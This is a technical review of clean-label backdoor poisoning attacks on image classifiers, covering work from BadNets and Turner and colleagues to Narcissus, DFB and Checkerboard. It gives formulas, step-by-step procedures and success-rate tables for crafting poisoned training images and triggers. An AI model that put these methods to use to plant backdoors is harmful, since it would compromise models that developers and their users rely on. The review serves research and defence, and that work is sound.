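Wrong labels make a trigger useful during training. If an attacker puts a small pattern on a picture of a frog and labels it "bird", nothing about the frog predicts that label, so the model has to use the pattern or memorise the picture. A clean-label attacker has to put the pattern on a picture of a bird, and the model can then predict the label from the bird and ignore the pattern. *Checkerboard* describes this as a competition between the trigger and the ordinary features of the target class.

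The training formula shows how uneven the competition is. Most classifiers turn the class scores $s_c$ into probabilities $p_c = e^{s_c}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$ and use the loss $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the label. In logistic regression, one training step on an image labelled as the target class $t$ then changes the weight between pixel $j$ and that class by

$$\Delta w_{t,j} = \eta\,(1-p_t)\,x_j,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose the model already gives a triggered bird a 0.99 probability of being a bird. The factor $1-p_t$ is then 0.01, and the trigger's pixels gain almost no weight. For a frog labelled "bird", to which the model gives a probability of 0.01, the factor is 0.99, so a single step strengthens the trigger 99 times as much. Deep networks are more complicated, but they have the same imbalance.

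Tsipras and colleagues tested BadNets using only correct labels. They put its black-and-white corner pattern on CIFAR-10 images of the target class, changed nothing else, and repeated the experiment for each of the ten classes. Even with 1,250 poisoned images, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50 percent for only one class, whereas 75 images had been enough for the attack to work with wrong labels.

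Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, point out that this conclusion rested on one experiment with CIFAR-10. They added a square of random pixel values to correctly labelled images from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, poisoning between 25 and 850 of 50,000 training images. The attack was weak on Fashion-MNIST, and poisoning more images hardly helped. It worked much better on CIFAR-10, especially with larger squares. Koffas and colleagues think this is because a colour trigger contains more information than a grey one. With wrong labels and at least 300 poisoned images, the same squares succeeded every time on both datasets.

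Their largest square covers 14 percent of a CIFAR-10 image, while the pattern that Tsipras and colleagues used covers less than 1 percent. A large, obvious patch can therefore partly make up for the disadvantage of correct labels, but an attacker who expects someone to look at the training images needs another method.

### Poisoning every image in the class

An attacker can make a model learn a tiny trigger by putting it on every training image of the target class. In *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018) picked one pixel position at random and set its blue value to 0 in all the images of one class, without changing the labels. After training, they changed the same pixel in test images of a second class. They tried this with six networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

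On CIFAR-10, the networks misclassified 42 to 90 percent of the altered test images. Networks trained on the original data misclassified 3 to 29 percent of images from the same class. The range on SVHN was similar, at 41 to 99 percent. These figures count all wrong answers, including classes other than the one the attacker wanted, so the attack success rates could be somewhat lower.

In this attack, the altered pixel predicts the label perfectly, so the model learns the pixel instead of the object and fails on ordinary images of the target class. Alberti and colleagues had also altered the validation images, so accuracy looked normal during training, but a developer who tested the model on unaltered images would notice the failure. When Tsipras and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images of a CIFAR-10 class, their model likewise misclassified every image of that class that lacked the trigger.

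Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) state in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption* that a usable backdoor needs a trigger that is sufficient, but not necessary, for the model to choose the target class. The attacker has to poison enough images for the model to learn the trigger, and leave enough clean ones for it to learn the object as well.

### A signal that people miss and networks detect

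Barni and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the model and can alter only some of the target class's training images. The attacker adds a fixed signal $v$ to each of them, so that $T(x) = x + v$. For MNIST digits, the signal is a ramp that gets brighter from left to right. In an image with $m$ columns, the amount added to the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$v(i,j) = \frac{j\,\Delta}{m},$$

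where $\Delta$ is the strength. At the strength of 30 that they used in training, each of the 28 columns is about one level brighter than the one before, and the last column is 30 levels brighter than in the original. People do not notice such a gradual change, but MNIST digits have an almost uniformly dark background, so a network can detect it easily.

The ramp did not work on photographs of traffic signs, where it gets lost among the other variations in brightness. Barni and colleagues replaced it with a wave,

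$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right),$$

with a strength of 20 and a frequency $f$ of 6, which gives six faint light and dark bands across the picture. They describe this trigger as almost, but not perfectly, invisible.

The table shows attack success rates on MNIST for four target digits. The first figure in each cell is for test images with the ramp at strength 30, the strength used in training, and the second is for test images with the ramp at strength 80.

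| Share of the target class poisoned | Target 2 | Target 4 | Target 7 | Target 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77% / 93% | 23% / 44% | 28% / 55% | 67% / 89% |
| 30% | 71% / 92% | 67% / 90% | 49% / 87% | 73% / 92% |
| 40% | 85% / 97% | 69% / 92% | 70% / 90% | 91% / 99% |

When the poisoned share of the class rose from a fifth to two fifths, the average success rate over the four digits rose from 49 to 79 percent at strength 30 and from 70 to about 95 percent at strength 80. Clean accuracy stayed above 97 percent throughout. When Barni and colleagues poisoned less than a fifth of the class, the attack quickly became less effective.

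The attack works much better when the trigger is stronger at test time than in the training images, as with the blended triggers of Chen and colleagues. But a ramp of strength 80 brightens the right edge of the test image by almost a third of the full range, so a person who saw the image would probably notice it.

The results on traffic signs were weaker. Barni and colleagues used the 16 most common German signs, with about 1,000 training images each, and poisoned 20 percent of one class. For four target signs, the average success rates were between 26 and 73 percent at the lowest test strength and between 78 and 93 percent at the highest. These averages cover only the seven of fifteen classes on which the attack worked best, so the averages for all fifteen must be lower. Poisoning a larger share of the class made little difference.

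Barni and colleagues write that an attacker who keeps the labels correct must poison a share of images ten times larger, based on an earlier attack with wrong labels that needed only 1 to 4 percent. This comparison may mix a percentage of one class with a percentage of the whole training set. Twenty percent of one MNIST digit is about 1,200 images, or 2 percent of the training set. If the earlier figure is a share of the whole training set, the two attacks needed similar numbers of images. The CIFAR-10 experiments by Tsipras and colleagues are better evidence of a gap, since they used the same trigger and dataset with both kinds of label.

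This attacker doesn't need to know the model, but needs some idea of what the training images look like to choose between a ramp and a wave. At test time, the attacker also has to add the signal to the whole picture, which means editing the image file.

### Making the object harder to recognise

Tsipras and colleagues made the object in each poisoned image harder to classify, instead of making the trigger easier to learn. In the formula above, this lowers $p_t$, so each training step gives the trigger more weight. They altered the images before adding the trigger, and kept the changes small enough for the label to still look right to a person. A program might flag the images as unusual, but a person who then checked them would see a poor picture of a bird labelled "bird".

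Their first method uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN. It contains a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of numbers $z$, called a latent vector, into a realistic picture. Nearby latent vectors give similar pictures, so moving gradually from one vector to another changes one picture smoothly into the other. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Train a GAN on images from the target class and one other class.
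2. Take an image $x_1$ from the target class and an image $x_2$ from the other class, and find the latent vectors that reproduce them best: $z_i = \arg\min_z \lVert x_i - G(z)\rVert_2$.
3. Generate a picture part of the way from the first to the second: $x = G\big((1-\tau)z_1 + \tau z_2\big)$.
4. Add the trigger and keep the label of $x_1$.

The number $\tau$ sets how far the picture moves towards the wrong class. (The paper prints the formula with $\tau$ and $1-\tau$ swapped, but in its figure a value of 0 gives the original frog and 1 gives the horse.) Tsipras and colleagues chose $\tau = 0.2$. In the same team's earlier manuscript on the attack, *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry report that smaller values did no better than the plain attack with correct labels when the target class was "deer". Larger values made the labels less plausible, so the attacker has little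 room to adjust $\tau$.

The second method puts adversarial examples into the training set. Using a surrogate model with weights $\theta$, the attacker looks for the image close to $x$ that has the highest loss for the correct label $y$:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} L(x', y, \theta).$$

A program finds this image in 100 small steps. Each step changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and the program scales the total change back if it exceeds the limit $\varepsilon$. Tsipras and colleagues settled on an $L_2$ limit of 300, which is about 5 levels per value when spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The attacker has no access to the model that the developer will train, so the method relies on the tendency of images that confuse one network to confuse others too.

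### How many altered images were enough?

The adversarial method achieved success rates above 50 percent for half of the CIFAR-10 classes with 75 poisoned images. The plain attack with correct labels was ineffective with fewer than 300 poisoned images. Accuracy on clean images did not change noticeably.

Stronger alterations work better but are easier to see. In the manuscript, Turner and colleagues report success rates above 70 percent for the class "airplane" with 75 poisoned images and limits of 600 or 1,200. At 600, a few images looked mislabelled, and at 1,200 the distortion was obvious. In their overview, Guo and colleagues give a success rate of 80 percent with 1.5 percent of the class poisoned, at a limit of 16 levels per pixel value. Turner and colleagues' manuscript lists that limit among the settings that occasionally made images look mislabelled, so the 80 percent figure overstates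 what the attack achieves when labels always look right.

The adversarial method worked better than the GAN, although both make images harder to classify. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the GAN's pictures are blurry and contain few strong features of any class. The model can then get the label right in training by learning a weak link between trigger and target class, but that link is too weak to override a clear picture of a truck at test time. An adversarial example contains features of a wrong class, so the model has to learn a link strong enough to outweigh them. To test this idea, they added random noise to the poisoned images before adding the trigger. A little noise made the attack more successful, but enough noise to wipe out the object's features made it less successful.

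### A fainter trigger that survives cropping

Those experiments used the full-strength pattern without data augmentation, the standard practice of randomly flipping and cropping training images to add variety. Flipping moves a trigger from one corner to the other, and cropping can cut it off. When Tsipras and colleagues turned augmentation on, the trigger in one corner became almost useless.

Tsipras and colleagues therefore put the pattern in all four corners of the image, mirrored so that a flip leaves the set of triggers unchanged. This restored the attack, and augmentation made it more successful than before. They suggest that augmentation makes the whole task harder, so the model is more likely to rely on the trigger.

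Fainter triggers required more poisoned images. In tests with dogs as the target class, 75 poisoned images were no longer enough when the pattern changed pixel values by only 16, 32 or 64 levels, but 300 still worked.

The final version combined the faintest of these patterns in all four corners with adversarial examples and data augmentation. It needed at least 300 images to succeed. Whenever the faint trigger worked on more than 20 percent of test images, the full-strength one worked on essentially all of them. The attack's best results therefore come from training images that look innocent and test images with a conspicuous pattern in every corner.

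### What if the attacker knows less?

By default, Tsipras and colleagues assume the attacker knows the model's architecture and training procedure and has access to data of the same kind as the training set. They argue this is realistic because developers tend to use standard architectures and public datasets. In an appendix, they test two weaker attackers.

One of them has no GAN and blends each training image $x$ with an image $z$ from another dataset, pixel by pixel: $x' = (1-\tau)x + \tau z$. The other creates adversarial examples with a surrogate model whose architecture differs from the developer's. The developer trained a residual network on CIFAR-10, while the attacker used a VGG network, chosen because adversarial examples transfer poorly between the two. The attacker trained the VGG network on 50,000 images from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes and image size as CIFAR-10.

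Both attacks did worse than the versions with full knowledge but better than the plain attack with correct labels, and the attacker with the VGG network did substantially better. Exact knowledge of the model therefore helps but is not essential. Even this weaker attacker had tens of thousands of labelled pictures of the same ten kinds of object. Similar data might be hard to find for a developer's private or unusual task.

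### A trigger that never appears in the training data

The third founding attack leaves the trigger out of the training images. It builds on *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), which describes targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor. This earlier attack made a model misclassify one particular test image without changing any labels. Shafahi and colleagues altered a training image so that it still looked like its own class to a person but had almost the same position in feature space as the chosen test image. The model then gave both images the same label.

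Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, turned the idea into a backdoor. They consider a developer who downloads a trained network and retrains its last layer on a few classes. The attacker picks a source class, whose images the model should later misclassify, and a target class. Let $\tilde{s}$ be a source image with the trigger pasted on, $x_t$ an ordinary image of the target class, and $\varphi(x)$ the features that the downloaded network computes just before its last layer. The attacker looks for a poisoned image $z$ that solves

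$$\min_z \lVert \varphi(z) - \varphi(\tilde{s})\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert z - x_t\rVert_\infty < \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 16$, every pixel value differs from the target image by less than 16 levels. A person sees a dog correctly labelled "dog", but the network computes features similar to those of, for example, a coffee pot image that contains the trigger.

This gets around the competition between trigger and object. The last layer calculates each class score as a weighted sum of the features, so for any weights $w_c$ that training produces,

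$$|s_c(z) - s_c(\tilde{s})| \le \lVert w_c\rVert_2\,\lVert \varphi(z)-\varphi(\tilde{s})\rVert_2.$$

If the features are close enough, a model that labels $z$ "dog" must also classify the triggered coffee pot as a dog. The label is correct for what a person sees in $z$, but not for the features the network uses.

One such image would only work for one source picture with the trigger in one place. Saha and colleagues therefore create many poisoned images together:

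1. Start with a set of random target images.
2. Choose an equal number of random source images and paste the trigger on each at a random position.
3. Pair each poisoned image with the nearest unused triggered image in feature space.
4. Change the poisoned images slightly to bring each pair closer, without exceeding the limit on pixel changes.
5. Repeat from the second step, up to 5,000 times.

Because the pairs keep changing, the poisoned images come to represent triggered source images in general. Making 100 of them took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

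### How well does the hidden trigger work?

In the main experiment, Saha and colleagues retrained the last layer of AlexNet to tell two ImageNet classes apart, using ten random pairs of classes. They made 400 poisoned images, chose the 100 with the closest features, and added them to 800 clean images of the target class. The training set also had 800 images of the source class, so the poisoned images were 11 percent of the target class and about 6 percent of the whole set. The trigger was a patch of random colours covering less than 2 percent of the picture.

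The clean model classified 98.7 percent of triggered source images correctly, compared with 43.7 percent for the poisoned model. The paper's introduction rounds these figures to 98 and 40 percent. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.3 to 98.2 percent. With two classes, every error on a triggered source image is a success for the attacker, so the attack success rate was about 56 percent, though it varied widely between pairs.

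Saha and colleagues also ran BadNets, which uses visible triggers and wrong labels, under the same conditions. The table shows attack success rates calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Poisoned images | Hidden trigger, correct labels | BadNets, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 44.5% |
| 100 | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| 200 | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| 400 | 78.6% | 77.7% |

Hiding the trigger and keeping the labels correct weakened the attack very little here. But BadNets does unusually badly in this setting, where the developer retrains only the last layer and the trigger can be anywhere in the picture. Abad and colleagues also found that visible patches work poorly when most of a network stays fixed. The table therefore does not show that a hidden trigger would match BadNets on a model trained from scratch.

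The size of the trigger at test time mattered more than how much the attacker changed the training images. Doubling the patch's width from 30 to 60 pixels raised the success rate from 56 to 88 percent, perhaps partly because a bigger patch sometimes covers the object. Raising the limit on pixel changes from 8 to 32 levels raised the success rate only from 54 to 58 percent.

The attack depends heavily on the developer leaving the network's features unchanged. When Saha and colleagues matched features from an earlier layer, the model misclassified about half of the triggered images when they retrained only the last layer, but 35 percent when they retrained the last three. Retraining changes the features, so images that were close together may move apart.

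The attack also works less well with more classes. In a 20-class task, with 400 poisoned images added to a class of about 1,100, the success rate was 69.3 percent for triggered images from one chosen source class. When the attacker wanted the trigger to work on every class, the rate fell to 30.7 percent, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Triggered images of many different objects are spread widely across feature space, so a small set of poisoned images cannot represent them all. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet task, with a single source class, the success rate was 36 percent with 400 poisoned images and 63 percent with 1,000.

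Saha and colleagues used the same AlexNet to make the poisoned images and to train the victim's classifier, so their attacker in effect knows exactly which network the developer will download. The attacker needs pictures of both the source and the target class, but not the developer's own images, since the researchers made the poisoned images from a separate set.

### Which attack came first?

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* and *Deep Learning Backdoors* credit different teams with the first clean-label backdoor, partly because Turner, Tsipras and Mądry wrote two versions of their paper. Barni and colleagues published their attack in February 2019, ten months before the revised version by Turner and colleagues. The earlier version is an undated manuscript, but Saha and colleagues cite it as a 2018 work, and it already contains the failed baseline, both ways of altering the images, and the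 faint and four-corner triggers. Turner and colleagues therefore came before Barni and colleagues, who do not cite the manuscript.

Guo and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the February 2019 paper, instead credit Alberti and colleagues, whose one-pixel attack dates from August 2018. That attack uses a trigger and correct labels, but it ruins the model's accuracy on the target class, so it does not meet the usual definition of a backdoor. Shafahi and colleagues used correct labels earlier, in April 2018, but without a trigger. The manuscript by Turner and colleagues is the earliest of these works to combine correct labels, a reusable trigger and normal accuracy on clean images.

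### The trade between knowledge and poisoned images

The attacker who knows least about the model has to alter the most images.

| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Poisoned images in the main tests | Share of the target class | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barni and colleagues, MNIST | None | About 1,200 to 2,400 | 20–40% | 2–4% |
| Tsipras and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Architecture and training procedure | 75 with a visible trigger, 300 with a faint one | 1.5–6% | 0.15–0.6% |
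| Saha and colleagues, ImageNet pairs | The exact pre-trained network | 100 | 11% | About 6% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the datasets, networks and success rates differ. The last percentage is high mainly because the training set has only 1,700 images.

*Narcissus* (2022) is too sweeping when it describes the earlier clean-label attacks as relying crucially on knowledge of the entire training set. Barni and colleagues' attacker needs only part of one class, and Tsipras and colleagues' weaker attacker used a different dataset from the victim's, although with less success. The description does fit Tsipras and colleagues' strongest results, for which the surrogate model was trained on the same dataset as the victim's model.

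A more practical limitation is that most of this evidence comes from very small pictures. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) reports that earlier clean-label attacks fail on high-resolution datasets. Saha and colleagues succeeded with 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photographs, but only against a developer who kept most of a known network unchanged. Later attacks, including *Narcissus* and *Checkerboard*, are designed to need far fewer poisoned images or less knowledge.

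## How little data and knowledge can a clean-label attack work with?

The hidden-trigger attack by Saha and colleagues depends on the developer leaving most of a known network unchanged. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) tried it on three kinds of network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. With 500 poisoned images, it succeeded about 5 percent of the time at best. The attack by Turner and colleagues did no better when limited to a faint trigger. The Sleeper Agent attack succeeded 76 to 87 percent of the time with the same number of images.

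### Matching the direction of training

Each training step is based on a gradient, a list of how much the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. The attacker would like the developer to train on images of a source class with a small patch $p$ stuck on and the target label $t$, but those labels would be wrong. Souri and colleagues instead look for small changes $\delta_i$ to correctly labelled target images $x_i$ that produce a similar gradient. The two gradients, averaged over $K$ source images and $M$ poisoned images, are

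$$g_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{x \in \text{source}} \nabla_\theta L(x+p,\,t,\,\theta), \qquad g_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \nabla_\theta L(x_i+\delta_i,\,t,\,\theta),$$

and the attacker minimises

$$A = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{train}} \cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{adv}}\rVert}.$$

$A$ is 0 if the gradients point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. When $A$ is close to 0, a training step on the altered images moves the weights in nearly the same direction as a step on mislabelled images with the patch. The model can therefore learn to respond to the patch even though no training image contains it.

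The attacker does this with a surrogate:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean training data.
2. Select the target-class images that produce the largest gradients.
3. Adjust these images in 250 small steps to reduce $A$, without changing any pixel value by more than 16 levels.
4. Pause four times along the way to retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data.

The attack retrains the surrogate because the victim's model will learn from poisoned images and so will behave differently from a surrogate trained only on clean ones. With randomly chosen images and no retraining, the attack succeeded 34 percent of the time. Retraining alone raised this to 59 percent, selecting images by gradient alone raised it to 63 percent, and doing both raised it to 85 percent.

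On CIFAR-10, the success rate rose from 25 percent with 50 poisoned images to 50 percent with 100, 72 percent with 250 and 85 percent with 500. These rates were measured only on triggered images from one chosen source class, and they varied widely between pairs of classes.

Souri and colleagues assume that the attacker knows neither the victim's architecture nor its training procedure, but in the tests above the surrogate and the victim had the same architecture. When they prepared the images on a single ResNet-18 and the victim used another architecture, the success rate was only about 30 percent. The rate rose to between 42 and 63 percent when they prepared the images on several networks, none with the victim's architecture. The attacker also needs a lot of data, because the surrogate is trained on the full training set, including every class.

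Unusually, the poisoned images do not have to come from the target class. When the attacker poisoned images from all classes and kept their correct labels, the attack succeeded 42 percent of the time with 1 percent of the training set poisoned, and 67 percent with 3 percent poisoned.

The attack also worked on the full ImageNet task. Souri and colleagues poisoned 0.05 percent of the training images and reached success rates of 44 and 41 percent on two networks. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, so 0.05 percent is about 640 images, or roughly half of the target class.

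### A trigger that resembles the target class

*Narcissus* reduces both the number of poisoned images and the data the attacker needs. It considers a face-recognition company that collects photographs from many users. A malicious user can alter their own photographs but may not know who else is in the dataset. The attacker therefore has only images of the target class and public images of the same general kind, such as other people's faces.

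Earlier attackers picked a trigger first and then looked for ways to make the model learn it. The *Narcissus* attacker instead calculates a trigger that already looks like the target class to a network. If $f_{\text{sur}}$ is the surrogate, $D_t$ the attacker's target-class images and $\ell$ the loss between the surrogate's output and a label, the trigger is

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_{x \in D_t} \ell\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta),\,t\big).$$

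Adding this pattern to a picture of a bird makes the surrogate even more confident that the picture shows a bird. The pattern depends mostly on what birds have in common and less on the network's boundary between birds and other classes, so the attacker can work without images of those classes.

To build the surrogate, the attacker trains a network on the public images and then briefly retrains it on the target class. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the public images came from TinyImageNet and belonged to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The attacker calculates the trigger in 1,000 steps, limiting changes to pixel values to 16 levels ($\epsilon = 16$). The attacker then adds the trigger to a few random target-class images and gives them to the developer. At test time, the attacker triples the trigger's strength, changing pixel values by up to 48 levels.

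With 25 poisoned images of birds, or 0.05 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set, the attack succeeded 97.4 percent of the time on images from all other classes. Three poisoned photographs were enough for a 99.9 percent success rate on a set of 12,454 celebrity faces. The paper suggests that faces are an easy case because they vary less than the objects in the other datasets.

The attacker's surrogate network does not need to share the victim's architecture. Across nine combinations of surrogate and victim networks, the success rate ranged from 82 to 100 percent and depended more on the surrogate's accuracy than on its similarity to the victim. Without retraining on the target class, the trigger still succeeded 86 percent of the time.

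*Narcissus* also describes a version for real objects, which it presents as the first workable clean-label physical attack. The physical attacks that Wenger and colleagues tested relied on wrong labels. Because a camera may record the trigger at any position or angle and with slightly different colours, the attacker limits it to a square of 8 by 8 pixels and optimises its average effect over random positions, rotations and colour shifts. The test used 50 poisoned images of bullfrogs from TinyImageNet. In this version, the attacker cannot strengthen the trigger at test time, because they cannot control the exact pixel values a camera records.

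### Choosing which images to poison

An attacker can also keep an ordinary trigger and choose more carefully which images carry it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Samples Are Born Equal*, look for images that are already hard to recognise, rather than altering images to make them harder, as Turner and colleagues did.

The attacker trains a surrogate model and ranks the target-class images by one of three scores: the loss on the image, the size of the loss gradient, or the number of "forgetting events", which are the times during training when the model stops classifying the image correctly. All three scores require a surrogate trained on every class.

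Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, wanted a score for an attacker who has only the target class. Their example is a botanical dataset in which each supplier photographs the one plant species that grows in its region. The attacker runs the images through a downloaded, pre-trained network and picks those that look least like the rest of the class. If $\varphi(x)$ is the network's feature list for image $x$, and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the $k$ most similar images in the class, the score is

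$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x_i)}{\lVert\varphi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\varphi(x_i)\rVert}\right).$$

A bird photographed from an odd angle would probably score high, since even its nearest neighbours look different.

With 250 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, or 0.5 percent of the training set, choosing them this way raised the success rate of a correctly labelled BadNets attack from 31 to 90 percent. The rate rose from 50 to 82 percent for the wave trigger of Barni and colleagues, but only from 29 to 48 percent for a blended trigger. According to the 2025 conference version of *Wicked Oddities*, another team had considered such an attacker and found the attacks impractical because they rarely succeeded or were too easy to notice. These results suggest that the team reached that conclusion partly because it chose images at random.

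Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, again assume an attacker who can train a surrogate on all classes. They argue that counting forgetting events ignores which wrong classes the surrogate predicts. The surrogate may mistake one dog image only for a cat, but another for a cat, a horse and a deer at different times. They prefer images that the surrogate misclassifies often and as many different classes. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 1 percent of the training set poisoned.

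| Images chosen by | BadNets patch | Blended pattern | Colour rounding, blue only | Colour rounding, all channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 37.2% | 53.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Loss | 52.7% | 59.4% | 28.0% | 47.9% |
| Gradient | 52.6% | 58.5% | 38.3% | 53.3% |
| Forgetting events | 71.7% | 71.1% | 74.4% | 78.1% |
| Forgetting events and variety of mistakes | 82.1% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 83.9% |

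The last row slightly overstates the attack's performance, because it shows the best of four ways to combine the two criteria, and the best one differed between triggers. A poor combination could do worse than forgetting events alone.

The two columns on the right are the most surprising. Their triggers are variants of BppAttack, which originally relied on wrong labels and control of training, neither of which the attacker has here. The attack almost never works with randomly chosen images, but it succeeds more than 80 percent of the time with well-chosen ones.

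Wu and colleagues also use selection to hide the trigger. A black patch is hard to see where an image is already dark, so they pick images that the trigger changes little. They put more of the trigger into the blue channel because people are less sensitive to changes in blue.

### Knowing only the name of the class

The *Narcissus* attacker needs some of the developer's target-class images. *DFB* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement. Its attacker knows only that the developer's classifier will recognise, for example, frogs, and collects other pictures of frogs from the internet.

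The attacker first trains a network to tell frogs from everything else in the collected pictures. A second network then learns to produce a faint pattern that, when added to a picture of a frog, stops the first network from recognising it. The *Narcissus* trigger does the reverse, making the target class easier to recognise. This method is closer to that of Turner and colleagues, except that one pattern both hides the object and acts as the trigger. The attacker can pick the single most effective pattern or make a new one for each image.

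The single pattern succeeded 98.8 percent of the time with 50 poisoned images, or 0.1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set. It succeeded 77.8 percent of the time with 25 poisoned images on TinyImageNet and 73.4 percent of the time with 20 on a set of traffic signs.

Ma and colleagues call the attack "data-free" only in the sense that it needs none of the developer's data. The attacker still needs enough outside pictures to train two networks, including pictures of the target class. The paper also states that the outside datasets share no classes with the training sets, which is hard to reconcile with a method that needs pictures of frogs in both. The outside pictures also have to be relevant. A trigger made from TinyImageNet had no significant effect when Ma and colleagues put it into the traffic-sign dataset.

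### Deriving a trigger without any images

*Checkerboard* designs its trigger without any pictures or a surrogate model. It uses a pattern that rarely occurs in photographs, so even a faint copy stands out. Brightening a whole picture by 10 levels would not work well, because photographs already vary in brightness by much more than that.

To make this precise, let $x$ be a random natural image and let $\Sigma$ be its covariance matrix, which records how much each pixel value varies and how the values vary together. The attacker adds a pattern $\delta$ with strength $\alpha$, so the triggered image is $x + \alpha\delta$. The paper measures how well a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights $w$, can separate triggered images from clean ones. This measure, the Fisher discriminant ratio, is the squared difference between the two groups' averages divided by the sum of their variances. With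 the best possible weights, it equals

$$\max_{w} \frac{(\alpha\, w^\top\delta)^2}{2\,w^\top\Sigma\, w} = \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

The result is large when $\delta$ changes images in a way that they seldom vary by themselves.

The attacker does not know $\Sigma$, and estimating it would take many images. *Checkerboard* replaces it with a general assumption about photographs, which is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. It also uses the same pattern in all three colour channels. If $g_i$ is the pattern's value at pixel $i$, between −1 and 1, the attacker then has to maximise

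$$\lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2,$$

where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants and each pixel's neighbours are those above, below, left and right of it. The squared difference between two neighbours is at most 4, which requires one to be 1 and the other −1. A chessboard pattern achieves this for every pair of neighbours at once, and it also makes every $g_i^2$ equal to 1. For the pixel in row $u$ and column $v$, the solution is therefore

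$$g_{u,v} = (-1)^{u+v},$$

or the same pattern with its signs reversed. The values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ do not matter, so there is nothing to estimate. The attacker makes alternate pixels $\alpha$ levels lighter and darker, which takes a fraction of a second. Most of the competing attacks needed between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds to prepare their images.

The derivation proves that the chessboard is the best pattern by this measure, but not that a network will learn it best. *Checkerboard* tests the second claim on CIFAR-10, with 20 poisoned images and a strength of 10 levels.

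| Pattern | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.6% |
| Calculated from the real covariance, colours free to differ | 10.2% |
| Two-by-two-pixel chessboard | 33.9% |
| Horizontal stripes | 58.4% |
| Vertical stripes | 84.0% |
| Calculated from the real covariance, same in all colours | 93.5% |
| One-pixel chessboard | 95.7% |

The chessboard performed best, but the second row is a problem for the theory. That pattern comes from the original formula and the real training images, without the simplifying assumptions, so it should have been among the best. It almost always failed until the three colour channels were required to match. Being statistically unusual is therefore not enough to make a trigger easy to learn. The stripes also support this conclusion, since the two directions performed differently even though the theory rates them equally on a square image.

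The attack itself worked with very few images. On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image gave a success rate of 74 percent, which rose to 96 percent when the attacker strengthened the trigger from 10 to 15 levels at test time. With 20 poisoned images, the average success rate over all ten target classes was 93 percent. An unpoisoned model assigned only 5.2 percent of images with the trigger to the target class, so the effect comes almost entirely from training on the poisoned images.

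Vision transformers, a newer kind of network, were harder to attack. Against a small one trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 36 percent of the time with 20 poisoned images and 54 percent with 100. This transformer was also less accurate on clean images, and the paper suggests that networks that learn the main task poorly may learn the backdoor poorly too.

*Checkerboard* goes further than *DFB* in designing the trigger without data, but the attacker still needs target-class images to carry it. In the tests, these images came from the developer's own training set. *DFB*'s fixed trigger also has to enter the training set on target-class images, so both attacks need a way to supply or alter them. Because *Checkerboard*'s pattern alternates with every pixel, the attacker has to edit the image file at test time, and resizing the picture afterwards would probably damage the trigger.

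### Comparing the results

Poisoning rates in the table are shares of the whole training set. The last column shows the poisoned model's accuracy, with an unpoisoned model's accuracy in brackets where the paper gives it.

| Attack | Dataset | Poisoning rate (images) | What the attacker needs | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper Agent, Souri and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1% (500) | Full training set, victim's architecture | 85.3%, one source class | 92.2% (92.3%) |
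| Sleeper Agent | ImageNet | 0.05% (about 640) | Full training set, victim's architecture | 44.0%, one source class | 67.8% (69.8%) |
| BadNets patch on selected images, Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1% (500) | Full training set | 82.1% | 95.0% |
| *Narcissus* | CIFAR-10 | 0.05% (25) | Target-class images, outside images | 97.4% | 95.2% (95.6%) |
| *Narcissus* | TinyImageNet | 0.05% (50) | Target-class images, outside images | 85.8% | 64.7% (64.8%) |
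| *DFB*, Ma and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.1% (50) | Outside images, including the target class | 98.8% | 95.5% (95.5%) |
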